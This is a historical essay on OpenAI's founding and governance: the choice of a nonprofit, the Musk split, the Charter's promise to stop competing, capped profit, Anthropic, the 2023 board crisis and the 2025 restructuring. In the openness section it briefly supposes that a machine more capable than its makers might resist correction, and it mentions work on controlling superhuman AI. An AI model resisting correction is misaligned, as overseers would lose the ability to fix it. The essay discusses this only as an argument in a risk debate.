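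In the same exchange, Musk said AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, so he would give the lab whatever time was useful, even if that meant less time for Tesla and SpaceX. He suggested the name "Freemind", to convey the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", a reference to *The Lord of the Rings*. Altman suggested "Axon" or something to do with Turing. Musk liked Turing but wanted to avoid alluding to the Turing test, which sounded too much like replacing people.

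### Writing the announcement

Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent Musk a draft announcement on 22 November. He wanted it to appeal to researchers, or at least to "the subset we want to hire". The lab would enter the field as a neutral group and talk about humanity winning rather than any one company. He believed in this message, but he also called it the best way to become a leading research institution.

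Musk also wanted a version of the announcement for the general public, because he saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us". He told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding instead of the $100 million then under discussion, so that the lab would not sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

Musk took over the press release's opening paragraphs on 8 December. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman, adding that he wasn't sure Brockman fully understood this. He was talking about the press release, though people often quote the line to explain why OpenAI was a charity. But in his draft he did offer researchers the nonprofit form as a reason to accept less money. He admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, then wrote that "the goal and the structure are right"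 and hoped that this would matter most to the best researchers.

In its announcement on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It kept Musk's idea that AI should extend individual human wills, and said that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage. It also said that when such AI came within reach, the world would need a leading institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. The word "superintelligence" does not appear. The sentence about low pay also changed, and now reads "the work is difficult".

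Musk had predicted that the press would mostly quote the opening of the announcement. Fortune (2015) quoted it that day and named Musk, Altman, Thiel and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the donors. The Future of Life Institute (2015), which had received $10 million from Musk for safety research earlier that year, republished the whole announcement. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said that AI should be freely available to everyone and not belong to one entity a million times more powerful than any person.

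That day's private emails were mostly about keeping the staff. Altman had heard that DeepMind planned to make massive counteroffers, and that its people were "literally cornering" recruits at NIPS, the field's main conference. He asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and he had. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that larger organizations hopelessly outgunned them, "but we have right on our side".

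The billion dollars was only a pledge. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) attributed the pledge to Musk. The announcement did not say this, but it fits his private promise to cover any shortfall. OpenAI (2024) said in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

### What the founders signed

A charity under section 501(c)(3) has no owners. It can charge for its work and take in more than it spends, as many nonprofit hospitals do, but it must put any surplus into its charitable purpose. It can pay a surgeon or a programmer a reasonable salary, even a high one, but it can't give them a share of the profits. It can't support candidates for office, and it can lobby only to a limited extent. Donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Since there are no shareholders to complain if the directors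 misuse the money, state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf.

These rules restrict who can benefit from a charity's money, but they don't prevent the charity from building a dangerous machine, keeping its research secret or owning a company.

OpenAI's lawyer filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, a few hours after Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs. The certificate, which is included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI submitted to California's charity regulator, gives the corporation's specific purpose as funding research, development and distribution of technology related to AI. The corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and it was not "organized for the private gain of any person". It could not issue stock, and if it closed, its remaining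 assets would have to go to another charity or to a government for public use.

The certificate does not mention AGI, safety or humanity. The promise to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" comes from a later restatement. The Verge's list gives the later wording but dates it to December 2015, which wrongly implies that the founders bound themselves to it from the start. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, also relies on the newer clause. The mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns changed late too. The programmer Simon Willison compared the returns year by year and found the first reference to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" in 2021.

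The legal purpose was much vaguer than the private one. Altman had told Musk in June that the mission was to create the first general AI. A vague purpose gives directors more freedom, and a charity that promised AGI in 2015 might also have sounded far-fetched. The phrase "when applicable" was also useful because it let the directors decide when openness applied.

The second key also seems to have disappeared. The bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017 have articles on directors, committees, officers, conflicts of interest and grants, but none on the release of dangerous technology. The directors are the only voting members, so they elect and remove one another. The form lists four directors: Musk, Altman and two officers, Christopher Clark and Jonathan Levy. It does not list Sutskever, although Altman's November plan had put him on the board.

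OpenAI applied for tax exemption in September 2016. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it told the tax authorities that it did not plan any joint ventures with for-profit organizations or "any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It promised to give its research away. Its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman.

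### Why a charity

Fear of superintelligence is the founders' most dramatic reason, but it doesn't by itself explain why they chose a nonprofit. DeepMind's founders had the same fear and started a company, then demanded an ethics board when they sold it. Altman's second key could also have worked in a company. The fear is a reason to choose a nonprofit only when combined with his argument that people who can't profit from a release will be less tempted to rush it. He made that argument in June, but the articles of the bylaws don't include the safeguard he designed for dangerous releases.

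Fear of one owner controlling AI explains the choice of a nonprofit better. This fear appears in both the private and the public emails, from Altman's wish that the technology should belong to the world to Musk's joke about the ring. A charity also has no shares, so Google could not buy OpenAI as it had bought DeepMind. But one person can still dominate a charity, especially if he pays for it. On 21 November Sutskever texted Brockman about Musk: "since he'll be bankrolling it it'll be hard to stop it". Musk's brief preference for a C corp also fits poorly with this explanation. He would hardly have proposed a company three weeks before the launch if he had thought that only a charity could keep AI out of one company's hands.

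Recruiting explains why the form survived the November discussions. The lab had no results, no products and far less money than Google. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what some researchers earned or could earn elsewhere:

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere |
|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year from DeepMind, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google |
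| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year from Facebook, an offer never put in writing |

By then OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 each plus 0.25% of some Y Combinator stock. Brockman estimated that 0.12% of that stock would be worth about $750,000 in eight years, which he discounted by 20% a year to about $125,000. By the same method, 0.25% was worth about $260,000, making the whole package worth roughly $535,000. Zaremba had given up more than half of what Facebook offered, but Schulman was financially better off at the nonprofit.

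Pay mattered to recruits as well as the cause. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut, and Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost an intern over a few thousand dollars a month. Musk told Brockman to offer more, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

OpenAI's nonprofit status also earned it goodwill outside the lab. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer. Musk stressed that the lab was unaffiliated with Tesla and was a nonprofit trying to develop safe AGI, "(and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions)". Huang promised OpenAI one of the first units. He might have done the same for any promising customer, but Musk evidently thought that being a nonprofit would help his case.

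Tax is a weaker explanation. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about the tax deductions he took for the roughly $38 million he had given by May 2017. If each dollar had saved him 40 cents in tax, the gifts would still have cost him about $23 million, and he received no shares for them.

Tax could still have affected the choice between a charity and a company. Court exhibits show that most of Musk's contributions went through a donor-advised fund he had opened in July 2014. A donor to such a fund takes the deduction when he pays money in, and recommends charities to receive it later. He can't use the money to buy himself shares. If Musk already had millions in the fund, a charity was a convenient way to spend them. Altman also had a practical reason to choose a nonprofit. He had just started a nonprofit research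 arm at Y Combinator, and the first recruits got their offer letters from that arm.

A charity also looked affordable. In a February 2016 email, Sutskever told Musk that the main obstacle to AI was a lack of key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". He considered large computer clusters helpful but less important. If he was right, a lab needed a few dozen excellent researchers, and a handful of rich donors could pay for them. In its announcement, OpenAI predicted that it would spend only "a tiny fraction" of its billion dollars in the next few years. OpenAI says it realized only in 2017 that it would need billions for computing power, and Sutskever's email supports this.

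Musk's lawyers gave a darker explanation in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), writing that Altman, Brockman and others had used promises of a nonprofit to solicit "donations, labor, and public goodwill". The founders did gain all three from the charity. But fraud would require them to have planned in 2015 to abandon it, and none of the released emails from that year shows such a plan. Musk also helped write the promises. A lawyer who advises nonprofits told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the application for tax exemption looked typical and that the plans for a different structure might have developed later.

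In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had believed a public charity was the most effective vehicle for the mission. OpenAI was defending a change of structure at the time, so it had a reason to describe the charity as a means that could be replaced. But the emails mostly support that description. Altman wanted a charity because he didn't want anyone to own the first AGI. Musk accepted one after briefly preferring a company, and both men found that it appealed to the people they most wanted to hire. By December 2016, Musk was telling colleagues that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake because it reduced the sense of urgency. He was judging it by whether it helped OpenAI catch up with DeepMind.

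### What the engineers wanted

The founding team had its own reasons for joining, beyond carrying out Altman's and Musk's plans. Most were researchers and programmers in their twenties or thirties, and the lab offered them things that had little to do with human extinction. OpenAI strongly encouraged them to publish, which many academics valued. They could also help choose the research in a lab of about ten people, and work with Sutskever, one of the most admired researchers in the field.

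The research plans in the tax application suggest what interested them. They wanted to train one program to solve many different games, build a robot that did housework, and make software that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. These problems could appeal to any machine learning researcher, including one who had never worried that superintelligence might be dangerous.

Brockman described his motives in a later interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Greg Brockman*. He had expected to become a mathematician, because a proof stays in "humanity's library" forever. Then he discovered programming, which had the same appeal but also let one person affect the whole planet. He thought that inventors rarely matter as much as they suppose. Two people invented the telephone on the same day, he said, and without Einstein somebody else would have found relativity, perhaps twenty years later.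 He thought a builder could instead change "the initial conditions under which a technology is born". His example was the internet, which stayed open for decades because its creators valued openness.

This gave an ambitious engineer a reason both to build AGI and to do it in a charity. If the technology is coming anyway, its builder need not feel responsible for its existence, and his most important choice is what kind of organization to build it in. Brockman gave the interview years after the founding and may have remembered his reasoning as neater than it was. But he did not invent the idea later, since Sutskever had used nearly the same words in an email to him and Musk in July 2017.

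### The community's part

The community had only a small direct part in founding OpenAI. Yudkowsky was not involved. The announcement named nine researchers and engineers, two co-chairs and five advisers, none of whom came from MIRI or Bostrom's institute. The advisers were established figures such as Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer, and Alan Kay, who had helped invent the modern personal computer. Moskovitz, the donor closest to effective altruism among Altman's five proposed governors, was not one of the launch funders. Thiel was a funder, but he had lost interest in MIRI by then.

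OpenAI's founders also had closer, though indirect, ties to the community. Muehlhauser had read Altman's drafts, and Musk and Sutskever had both been in Puerto Rico that January. Brockman had run a reading group on LessWrong at Stripe, so he knew the community's arguments well before he met Musk, and before anyone paid him to take them seriously. Running the group doesn't prove that he agreed with them, because people also join reading groups to argue and to see their friends.

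The community's indirect influence was much larger, and it came mostly through Bostrom's book, which Altman and Musk had both recommended in public. Altman began his May email by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, which suggests he thought it could be dangerous. Without the community's warnings, the two men might still have started a lab to compete with Google, but they would have had much less reason to worry about who owned it.

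The founders hoped that distributing the technology widely would itself provide safety, a remedy they did not take from the community. Yudkowsky wanted to solve the problem of a machine's goals before anyone built it, and Bostrom's book did not support handing out the technology. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a *Wired* fact-checker that many agents of about the same ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". This works if the machines improve at similar speeds, but if one pulls far ahead in a few days, as Yudkowsky expected, the others can't restrain it.

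Scott Alexander made this objection on Slate Star Codex six days after the launch, in a post called "Should AI Be Open?". On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk a link to the post and warned him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues.

Sutskever answered within the hour. He stated the objection fairly and didn't dispute it. If AI improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", though he thought sharing everything was the right strategy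 for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

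## Whether the founding ideas bound the labs

Sutskever conceded Alexander's point about openness sixteen days after the post appeared. The community's arguments could evidently reach a lab's leaders quickly, but it is harder to tell whether they changed what the lab did. Some people who worked at the labs or funded them think the ideas shaped decisions about who should control AGI and when to hold a system back. Sceptics think the labs set the ideas aside whenever following them cost money.

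Only a decision where a lab's founding ideas conflicted with its financial interests can show which of these views is right. When both favored the same choice, the lab might have made it for the money alone.

### Openness

Alexander opens his case in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) with a fable. In the 1920s, some rich people fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

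Alexander then described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who tests his machine until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If they start even, Dr. Amoral wins because he skips the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead, but publishing everything removes that lead. Suppose Dr. Good is three years ahead and his tests take two years. He finishes a year before Dr. Amoral if he keeps his plans secret, but if he publishes them, Dr. Amoral can build the machine at once, two years before the tests are done.

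Alexander accepted that openness could stop one owner of AI from gaining too much power. But he thought this benefit depended on slow progress and machines that were easy to control, and he doubted both. Like Yudkowsky in his debate with Hanson, he argued from evolution that the last steps to human-level AI might be quick. On control, he noted that Google Maps still occasionally sent drivers off cliffs after years of testing. Google can correct the program, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist correction.

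He also went through the dangers that openness was supposed to prevent. He argued that if AI advanced slowly, governments could break up a monopoly, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. If it advanced quickly but stayed obedient, a villain could do terrible harm with it, which was a reason not to publish the research. He also preferred a world ruled by Google to human extinction.

The argument has two gaps. First, Alexander compared an open lab with a secretive and careful one, but a secretive lab can also be careless, and outsiders would then find it harder to notice. Second, Dr. Amoral needs hardware as well as the plans. Sutskever's version specified an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware", which very few people have.

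Safety researchers themselves disagreed about openness, according to Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016), and many of them also feared that a few people would control AGI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term but found the longer-term effects complex. Hassabis expressed no such doubts in his email to Musk, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), but he was running the lab that OpenAI had been founded to challenge.

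OpenAI became less open, as the argument required. At the launch, Altman had said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Willison found that in its 2018 tax filing, OpenAI dropped the sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text, because it feared misuse. When it released the far more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, it published nothing about the model's size or training, citing both competition and safety.

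By the time of GPT-4, secrecy also protected a very valuable product, so GPT-4 is poor evidence that the idea constrained OpenAI. GPT-2 is better evidence, because OpenAI had no product to protect and many researchers mocked its decision to withhold the full model, which it released nine months later. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in hindsight, though he said OpenAI learned from it to release its systems in stages.

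### A seat on the board

Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI about openness when OpenAI launched. By March 2017, OpenAI had written that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. That month it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, eight times what it gave MIRI that year. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee safety and governance.

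Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) argues that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. The grant to OpenAI bought no shares. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more work on alignment and policy.

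Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI hardly needed the money, so it was mainly getting an endorsement. His claim about the money looks weaker now, because OpenAI's donors never came close to giving the billion dollars it had announced.

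The effect of Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is hard to judge because board discussions are confidential. He could advise, but with one vote he could not block a decision alone. He was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, and he left in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start a competitor.

### The quarrel over an AGI dictatorship

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers, but by the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game *Dota 2*, and its results kept improving with more computing power. In emails that OpenAI has published, he asked Musk to help get the lab from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and estimated that building AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, a ceiling ten times the sum in the launch announcement.

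The founders agreed that they probably needed a company. During a discussion of corporate law on a call in September, according to notes that OpenAI released in 2026, Sutskever suggested giving it the mission "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". Both "ex risk", short for existential risk, and "friendly", which was Yudkowsky's word, were terms the community used.

They could not agree on who would control the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. In a late-night email he proposed that he appoint four directors, while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. He expected the board to grow to about sixteen, which would reduce his share of the votes from 57% to 25%. But under his proposed rules, adding a director would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so his four appointees could have kept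 the board at seven indefinitely. Musk described the plan as only approximately right, and he may not have noticed that it gave him this power.

In an email of 20 September, a court document published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms gave him a path to absolute control of AGI. They wrote that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis might create one, and they thought it foolish to respond with a structure that could let Musk become dictator himself. They also asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

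Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding the lab until they committed to staying. That November, Brockman noted that Musk estimated he had supplied 70% of the lab's cash. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs.

Refusing Musk is the best evidence from OpenAI's early years that an idea constrained the founders. It risked their funding, and they did it for the reason the lab had given for existing. In the same email they offered to give up their shares and let him fire them easily if he would accept some other check on his power. That makes it less likely that they refused for the more selfish reason of not wanting him as a boss.

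The same email also supports the sceptics. Brockman and Sutskever admitted they had nearly accepted Musk's terms because they were thinking about the money they might make within two or three years. They compared themselves to AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe anyone will build AGI.

The founders felt less bound to the nonprofit form. "Cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," Brockman wrote in his journal on 6 November, because if they created a company three months later, "then it was a lie". In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, to keep the moral high ground. He added that safety work had to be more than a fig leaf, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Musk proposed merging the lab into Tesla, the others refused, and he left the board that February.

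### The promise to stop

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, committing itself to put humanity's interests ahead of anyone else's. It also promised, unusually, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

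This promise addressed the race Alexander described, because Dr. Amoral gains less from haste if the others in the race have agreed to help Dr. Good. It was also easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a competitor was careful enough, whether it was close enough and what "assisting" meant. Two labs with identical promises could each decide that the other was reckless, and neither would stop competing.

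Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI, made the promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation based partly on his notes. As the deal closed, he reportedly found that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any such merger. If that is right, OpenAI traded away most of the promise's value for money about fifteen months after making it. Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he wrote the notes while he worked at OpenAI, and the veto is a contract term, which is easier to check than a motive.

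OpenAI has never announced that the promise applied. It was still on the company's website in August 2026, although insiders told the *New Yorker* that the Charter no longer guided OpenAI's behaviour. Altman left the promise out of his principles of April 2026, writing only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

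### Profit with a ceiling

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

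The company also required investors and employees to sign agreements that put the Charter before their profits. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote when the mission and the investors' interests conflicted.

A limit of 100 times is very high, but it wasn't purely symbolic, since DeepMind's value rose about 140 times between Thiel's investment and its sale. The founders expected AGI to be worth far more than that, so the cap was a serious promise if they were right, though it would cost investors almost nothing if they were wrong. A later change allowed the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it about every four years.

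The founders still believed that they could avoid selling products. They wrote in March 2019 that they would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products". In July they made Microsoft their preferred partner for selling what they invented. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing would pay for building AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse to license anything that went against the mission. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, and it soon became one of the world's best-known consumer products.

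Under one term of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the most powerful system would not belong to a shareholder. In October 2025 the two companies extended those rights to 2032 and included models built after AGI. They also agreed that a panel of experts would have to confirm any claim to have reached AGI. Willison, who traced the clause through OpenAI's statements, found that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. The clause had little financial effect on Microsoft while AGI seemed remote, and it disappeared as the prospect became real enough to affect the value of Microsoft's rights.

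### The researchers who left

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He, his sister and five other former colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, and several more OpenAI researchers joined them. They said they wanted a lab with safety at its centre. Amodei had also lost confidence in Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, he wrote in his private notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

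The community's donors helped fund Anthropic from the start. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, led the next round in 2022 and supplied about $500 million of its $580 million. His exchange collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The administrators of the bankrupt business sold the Anthropic stake for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

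The people who made these investments could hope for a profit. But in 2021 Anthropic had no product, and few ordinary investors would have led a round for a company whose founders talked so much about the dangers of their work. The community's ideas determined who invested and gave the founders a reason to leave a lab that was already one of the best in the field.

Anthropic faced its first costly test in the summer of 2022, when it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, and did not release it. Amodei has said that he wanted to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. Once its competitor had started the race, Anthropic stopped holding back, and it released Claude to the public in March 2023. The delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal of money, though nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have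 done as well as ChatGPT. The explanation for the delay comes from the company, which gains from a reputation for restraint, but a lab interested only in money would have had little reason to wait.

### Five days in November 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a "superalignment" team, which would work on controlling machines smarter than people. Sutskever was one of its two leaders. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added computing power. If the total grew fourfold a year, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be less than 0.1% of the supply in 2027. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* found that the team got only 1% or 2% of the computing power, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

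By then Sutskever had tried to remove Altman. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted to dismiss him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question website Quora, and two directors with ties to effective altruism, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley was a trustee of a British effective altruist charity.

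The founders had designed the nonprofit board for a situation like this. Its members owed nothing to investors and could dismiss a chief executive they did not trust. When OpenAI's executives warned that the company might fall apart, Toner answered that its collapse could be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company, but the talks failed. That was the closest OpenAI is known to have come to merging with a competitor it might have considered safer.

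The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever changed sides and signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the directors had explained themselves very badly. But the employees also had a lot of money at stake, because the dismissal threatened an upcoming sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In 2015 Altman had planned to avoid this conflict by paying researchers in other companies' shares. OpenAI later paid them with a share of its own profits instead, which gave them a strong reason to oppose the board in 2023.

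The role of effective altruism is still disputed. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI in 2019, blamed the directors' belief in it. Toner and McCauley did have ties to the movement, and Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman had responded to the paper by trying to remove her from the board.

But two votes out of six were not enough to remove anyone, and neither D'Angelo nor Sutskever belonged to the movement. Sutskever had gathered evidence against Altman in memos, one of which lists "Lying" first among his faults. Toner later said that Altman had misled the board about safety procedures and had not told it in advance about ChatGPT. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for three of the five days, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm that reviewed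 the removal for the new board concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused it and that Altman's conduct had not required it, but the firm did not produce a written report.

The complaints about honesty seem to be the main reason for the dismissal. Effective altruism helps explain why two directors were on the board, and perhaps why they were willing to risk the company's collapse. A director who thought OpenAI was an ordinary software business would have found that risk much harder to accept.

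### What the law held in place

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, the decision followed discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, either of whom could have blocked the original plan. Former employees, legal scholars and Musk had campaigned against that plan.

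The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, judged that Microsoft had apparently won substantial concessions.

Suppose that the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in all before the nonprofit received anything. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real total, but the example shows what the nonprofit exchanged:

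| If the company is eventually worth | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new terms are better for the Foundation if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse above that. The Foundation also has the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would recover some of the difference. But it gave up the most if AGI creates enormous wealth, which is the future OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

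The attorneys general protected the nonprofit's control better than its claim on profits. They insisted that the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety. OpenAI had already said that the mission would guide every safety decision. But its official mission statement had become shorter. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the statement in nine years of tax filings, and the latest version no longer includes the word "safely".

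Musk wanted a court to undo the restructuring and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion. By the time the jury began deliberating in May 2026, he had two claims left against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He alleged that they had broken a charitable trust by misusing money given for a charitable purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the nine jurors unanimously found both claims barred by the statute of limitations. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

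Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024. His claim about the charitable trust had a three-year limit, so it was in time only if he had no good reason to know of the alleged wrong before 5 August 2021. He said he understood it only later. OpenAI pointed to much earlier events, such as sending him an advance copy of the capped-profit announcement in 2019.

The verdict did not settle what the founders had promised Musk, whether Microsoft had helped in any breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should have counted against him. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and pledged to appeal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). No appeal was yet pending on the day of the verdict. The judge suggested that one would be difficult, because when the deadline passed is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

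In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, each with a second body above its board. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. But when OpenAI's restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, a single share, which the seven founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders will have almost no say. The founders lose that vote if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

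## Whether the warnings hastened what they warned of

Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation exist partly to restrain a race to build AGI. Some people think the superintelligence community started that race, or at least brought it forward, by persuading ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else they could work on.

The best-known statement of this view is Sam Altman's post of 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". He said Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was partly teasing a man who thought OpenAI might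 kill everyone. But he also believed that the safest future was one in which AGI came soon and then improved gradually, so he may have meant some of the praise. Altman knew first-hand why he had helped to start OpenAI, although his posts from 2015 drew much more on Bostrom than on Yudkowsky.

Émile Torres makes the same claim as an accusation in a 2024 Salon essay, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, which argues that the people who warn of extinction have done more to speed up AGI than the enthusiasts who openly want it sooner. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain. The essay attributes their behavior to a belief that somebody will build AGI eventually and that they are the best people to do it. Yudkowsky once reasoned this way. In a video posted in 2011, he explained why the Singularity Institute existed: "Someone has to do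 it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter quotes the video under the LessWrong post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they regard two effects of the institute's work with "ambivalence or regret". One is that it introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder. The other is Yudkowsky's part in the founding of OpenAI, for which the book cites only Altman's post. Alton's *Spectator* article, *The end is nigh*, also repeats Altman's words, so neither the book nor the article is independent evidence for the claim about OpenAI.

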